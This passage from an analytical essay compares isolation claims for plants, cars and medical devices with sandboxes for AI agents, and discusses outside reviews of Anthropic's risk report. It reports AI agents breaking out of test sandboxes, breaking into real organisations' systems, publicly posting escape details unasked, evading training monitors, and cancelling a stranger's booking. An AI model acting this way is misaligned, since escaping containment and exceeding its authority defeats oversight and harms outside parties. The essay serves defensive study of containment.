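Anthropic's last remedy is for testers to change the prompt's wording from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". They should also list the targets and actions the exercise allows.

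The old sentence was a claim to the agent that its environment was isolated. If the claim was false, the agent had a reason to treat the real internet as part of the game. The new sentence remains valid whether or not the barrier works, and it makes clear that an agent should stop if it finds itself online. The change would probably have helped most with Opus 4.7, which responded to hints about authorisation.

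Instructions alone do not reliably contain agents. The ExploitGym prompts made it clear that agents should use only the intended flaw, and METR found that agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did better, but at 30 percent developers still need a sealed sandbox, and Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

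## What makes an isolation claim believable, for machines and for agents

The table below compares the main cases. The grade rates the evidence against each isolation claim, from 1 (harm or disruption in service) to 5 (allegation). A dash means that nobody has published such evidence.

| Case | Claim, and who made it | What came to light | Way of failing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | A firewall protects the plant network (plant staff) | A worm arrived over a consultant's line behind the firewall | Undeclared connection | 1 |
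| Browns Ferry, 2006 | The control network has no link outside the plant (TVA) | Heavy traffic stopped both pumps, source unknown | Not established | – |
| Natanz, about 2010 | An air gap keeps outsiders out (the operators, as others tell it) | A worm apparently came in on a USB drive | Carried-in data | 4, with the route known at second hand |
| "Sideways" flight, 2015 | Nobody could reach flight controls by the methods described (United) | An FBI agent's account of what a consultant told him | Not established | 5 |
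| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | The radio is "Not a Bridge" (component list) | Researchers changed a chip's software and sent messages to the brakes | Alterable gateway | 2 |
| Hospira Plum A+, 2015 | "Separation" between network module and pump (Hospira, as a researcher recalled) | A cable carried updates that the pump did not check | Undeclared connection or misused permitted channel, depending on Hospira's words | 4 |
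| Tesla Model S, 2016 | The gateway passes only certain commands (Tesla's design) | Researchers replaced the gateway's software | Alterable gateway | 2 |
| Little Bird helicopter, 2017 | An intruder in the camera compartment cannot disturb the flight (DARPA's researchers) | Professional attackers tried and failed | Held | – |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | A secure architecture "on paper" (the plant's design) | Intruders reached the shutdown controllers through loose firewall rules | Misused permitted channel, perhaps also an undeclared connection | 1 |
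| BMW, 2018 | The gateway blocks unlisted messages (BMW's design) | Researchers got other messages through | Misused permitted channel | 3 |
| Boeing 787, 2019 | The design isolates entertainment from critical systems (Boeing) | Flaws in a component between them, but no complete route | Not established | 4 |
| Kudankulam, 2019 | Control systems stand alone (plant official) | Malware on the office network | Not established | – |
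| B. Braun, 2021 | A flaw in the network module does not affect the pump (B. Braun) | Researchers doubled a dose on a test bench | Misused permitted channel | 2 to 3 |
| Polish heating plant, 2025 | A private network leads only to the grid company (unstated assumption) | Intruders came from a wind farm on the same network | Undeclared connection | 1 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The test environment is isolated (OpenAI) | Agents got out through a package service | Misused permitted channel and alterable gateway | 1 |
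| Anthropic and Irregular, 2026 | "No internet access" (Anthropic's prompt) | The machines were online | Undeclared connection | 1 |

Some of these claims look clearer in the table than they were at the time. There is no record of anyone at the Polish plant saying where the private network led, and the Jeep's label comes from a paper by the people who broke into it. After a failure, it is easy to write down a claim that the failure disproved. A claim written down beforehand, like the one in Anthropic's prompt, makes a fairer test because nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

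Most of the five failures in service came through a link that nobody had listed or one that somebody had allowed. Replacing a gateway's software is more prominent in the car research, perhaps because a gateway is an obvious target for researchers. Five cases are too few to rank the four ways of failing, but an operator with limited time should probably look for unlisted cables and accounts before paying anyone to study the gateway's code.

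### Why the cases give no failure rate

Eleven of the sixteen claims in the table failed, if the usual account of Natanz is right. That proportion can't be generalized to all isolation claims, because a claim got into the table only if somebody tested it or something went wrong, and somebody then published the result. For example, the regulator had no reason to write about a nuclear plant that the Slammer worm failed to enter.

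Failures can also go unrecognized. Staff at the Saudi plant blamed the first shutdown on faulty equipment, and the open connection in Irregular's test machines went unnoticed for about half a year. The published record therefore omits an unknown number of false claims and an unknown, probably much larger, number of true ones, so we can't estimate from the eleven known failures how often isolation claims are false.

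The cases are still useful because other operators can learn from a well-documented failure where to look for flaws. But the cases cannot show that confident makers are usually wrong, since nobody hears about the ones who were right.

To estimate how often isolation claims are false, investigators would have to start with a list of claims instead of a list of failures. The list might cover every infusion pump on sale in one country, or every sandbox that an AI company used in one month. The investigators would draw claims from it at random and fix the wording of each one before testing. Equally skilled testers with no stake in the result would spend the same amount of time on each system. The investigators would also plant hidden connections in some systems to measure how many the testers miss. They would publish every result, including those from tests that found no connection.

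Nobody has published such a study. McGurk's figures for American industry came from companies that had asked for help, and he did not record what they had believed about their networks. The FDA may be in the best position to do better, because it already receives security test reports for new medical devices. It could publish totals without naming any product, although the tests would differ a lot in quality.

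In August 2026, Anthropic published a kind of result that usually goes unreported. It had run automated searches through transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Where the evaluation had run inside the company's own sandbox software, the searches found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of anything outside the sandbox. This is more informative than an absence of reports, because Anthropic looked for escapes. But it did not say how many evaluations it searched or how many misconfigurations it found, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

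### What a clean test is worth after fifty changes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a buyer thinks a claim of isolation has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that when a system has a hidden path, testers who attack it find the path 70 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true and 500 are false. The testers find a path in 350 of the false ones and miss it in the other 150, so 650 claims pass the test, of which 500 are true. Passing the test therefore raises the buyer's confidence in a claim from 50 percent to about 77 percent.

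The system then changes as staff install updates, replace a server and give a supplier remote access. If each of 50 changes has a 2 percent chance of opening a path, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The buyer's confidence in the claim should therefore fall from 77 percent to about 28 percent (0.77 × 0.36), which is lower than it was before anyone tested the claim.

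Starting with more trust barely helps, since a buyer who began at 90 percent would reach 97 percent after the clean test but fall to 35 percent after the 50 changes. If the original test were then repeated and came back clean, the first buyer would rise from 28 percent to about 56 percent. That is still well below the 77 percent reached after the first test, because by then a path is much more likely to exist.

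A quick check after every change does far more to preserve confidence. If it caught 99 percent of newly opened paths and staff closed them, confidence would fall only from 77 percent to 76. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a similar check for agents. Before any agent runs, operators should use a program to verify that the sandbox enforces its rules, just as programmers routinely test their code.

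The example assumes that changes only open paths, although many updates close them, and that each change is independent of the others. It also assumes that the automatic check tests for the right thing. For example, a check for a direct internet connection would have passed OpenAI's containers every day until the break-in.

Even so, the arithmetic helps explain why isolation claims are easier to believe for one-way links and small verified kernels than for firewalls. Owners rarely alter these links and kernels, and engineers who change a verified kernel such as seL4 have to repeat the affected parts of the proof. A firewall's rules may change every week. A buyer should therefore ask for the date of the last test and a list of what has changed since.

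### Six runs in 141,006

In its July review of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of them, or about one run in 23,500.

For most machines, one break-in per 23,500 attempts would be a very low rate. A car's gateway may never be targeted by a skilled attacker. An AI company routinely makes that many attempts, because one evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and every run of a cybersecurity evaluation is an attempt to break into something. At this rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins.

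That forecast depends on the runs being independent, and they were not. All six took place in one supplier's environments, and four attacked the same company, so it would be just as reasonable to count three incidents, or a single misunderstanding about internet access. The next million runs might produce no break-ins once somebody closes the connection, or thousands if another supplier has made the same mistake in a popular test.

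The count of six also covers only break-ins. The claim of "no internet access" was false in every run with a live connection, including those in which Claude never looked outside, and Anthropic has not said how many of those there were. The claim must have been false at least as often as Claude broke in, and possibly far more often.

The choice of denominator matters just as much, so a company that quotes a failure rate for its sandboxes needs to say exactly what it counted and what it divided by. When Anthropic found a seventh run that the July review had missed, it gave no new total. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, which sounds nearly 3,000 times safer than one in 23,500,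 even though the sandboxes were the same. The larger search included many tasks in which nobody had told Claude to attack anything, and a single run may leave several transcripts.

### How far the machines resemble the agents

The best reason to apply the older cases to AI agents is that the organisations are similar, more than the computers. OpenAI's package service connected agents that the company regarded as separate, much as the mobile network in Poland connected a heating plant to a wind farm. Anthropic and Irregular did not check whether the test machines were offline, and staff at Davis-Besse trusted a firewall without knowing what bypassed it. In both cases, two groups each had only some of the relevant information. AI companies have suppliers, deadlines and departments like other organisations, so there is no reason to expect them to avoid these mistakes.

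The eleven attacks on real agents in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also resemble the older failures. All eleven sent information somewhere it should not have gone, but only two involved tampering with the trusted part of the system, so misused channels were, roughly speaking, much more common than altered gateways. The paper's researchers chose the attacks as representative rather than at random, so these figures, like those in the table above, do not give a failure rate.

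The paper also warns that a user may approve a request without understanding it, an administrator may set the rules too loosely, and a developer may leave a gap in the software that enforces them. The loose firewall rules at the Saudi plant were an administrator's mistake of this kind.

The comparison is weaker for the untrusted system. A car radio threatens the brakes only after somebody breaks into it, and few people have both the skill and a reason to do so. An agent may look for a way out simply because the boundary keeps it from finishing its task. CoSAI recounts an episode that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to stay inside a container during a test, but it got out and emailed the researcher testing it. A simulated user had asked it to get out and send a message, but it also posted details of how it had got out on several public websites, which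 nobody had asked for. Anthropic notes that the model reached none of the company's internal systems, and does not regard the episode as a full escape from containment.

Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on the avionics of an airliner in service, or harm to a patient from a hacked infusion pump. This is partly due to good engineering, but also partly because few people want to do such things. That record is less reassuring for agents, because an agent under test makes its own attempts to get past a barrier. A weak barrier that would last for decades in a hospital may fail within a month around an agent.

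Barriers that were good enough for ordinary software may not contain the strongest models. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a capable agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not one built specifically for strong isolation.

A model in training may learn to get past its monitor, a problem carmakers don't have. Training makes the model better at whatever earns a high score, which can include evading a monitor that keeps blocking a shortcut to that score. When Anthropic added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments, it had to modify the version it used in evaluations to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

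Agents also need more connections than most machines. A brake controller can do its job with a short list of messages that hardly changes over the life of the car, but an agent's job may change with every request. Web browsers handle a similar problem fairly well. They run untrusted code constantly, but they usually know which address each piece came from and can restrict it accordingly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that with agents, it is hard to establish where an instruction in a document came from, and there is no dependable way to let the agent follow it with reduced authority.

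An isolation claim can therefore be true and still not prevent harm. CoSAI describes an assistant built on Claude that was supposed to book a gym class and, without being asked to, cancelled a stranger's reservation through a booking system it had permission to use. No sandbox would have prevented this, because the assistant's credential limited which service it could contact but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI concludes that operators should think of an agent as an insider, meaning something with access and ability, whatever its intentions. For an agent with access to email and accounts, that is a better comparison than the car radio. Employers rely on signing limits and a second person checking the books, rather than on office walls, to stop a dishonest bookkeeper.

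Isolation is quicker to replace for agents than for machines, which makes agents easier to protect in that respect. An aircraft flies for decades with much of its original wiring, and a carmaker can send out new software within weeks but not new wiring. An AI company can delete a sandbox, build another and test it the same afternoon. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and by 31 August it had added live monitoring, moved its riskiest internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and restarted the evaluations.

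The same speed produces many changes, and the invented example above suggests that changes can make an isolation claim false even if it was true when tested. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults that included misconfiguration, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Most of these faults may have had nothing to do with isolation. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The same thing happened at OpenAI in June, in a case that did concern isolation.

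On balance, the older cases are a good guide to how isolation around an agent will fail, but they don't reliably predict how often it will. They are even less reliable for predicting how much harm will follow, because in most of them the untrusted system did nothing harmful until a person took it over.

### What an outside reviewer can see

Most of the evidence about how AI companies confine their agents comes from the companies themselves. METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, published on 20 October 2026, is one of the few outside checks, and it shows what such checks add and what they miss.

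Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It divides the argument into eight claims of varying strength. For example, it describes harm from one kind of hidden misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument relies on sandboxing alongside other safeguards, including monitoring and reviews of code changes. The report also lists its own limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claims this specific are much easier to challenge than the claim that a system is "isolated from critical systems".

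Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on METR's behalf that the risk had probably been low as of July, but for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

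The change in why the risk was judged low matters more than the agreement that it was low. Good barriers can keep the risk low as models improve, but reassurance based on the models' limits no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. Somebody who read only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known which reason it rested on.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not try to get out of a sandbox. A reviewer who works this way can find a gap in the reasoning or a claim that the evidence does not support, but cannot find a connection that the company itself does not know about. Before July, nobody could have learned from Anthropic's documents that Irregular's machines were online.

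Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR says that the company's comments led to small changes to wording and method but did not alter any conclusion. The veto right still creates a selection effect like the one that distorts the table, because the public sees only the reviews that companies allow and doesn't know how many, if any, they block.

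An investigator with access to the records can go further. METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The arrangement has already been useful, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

Better access for reviewers does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. On 5 November METR published two further assessments, about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, using a great deal of private data that the company had shared. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning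 threshold. In the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, whereas the FAA and Boeing have told passengers less than this about the 787.
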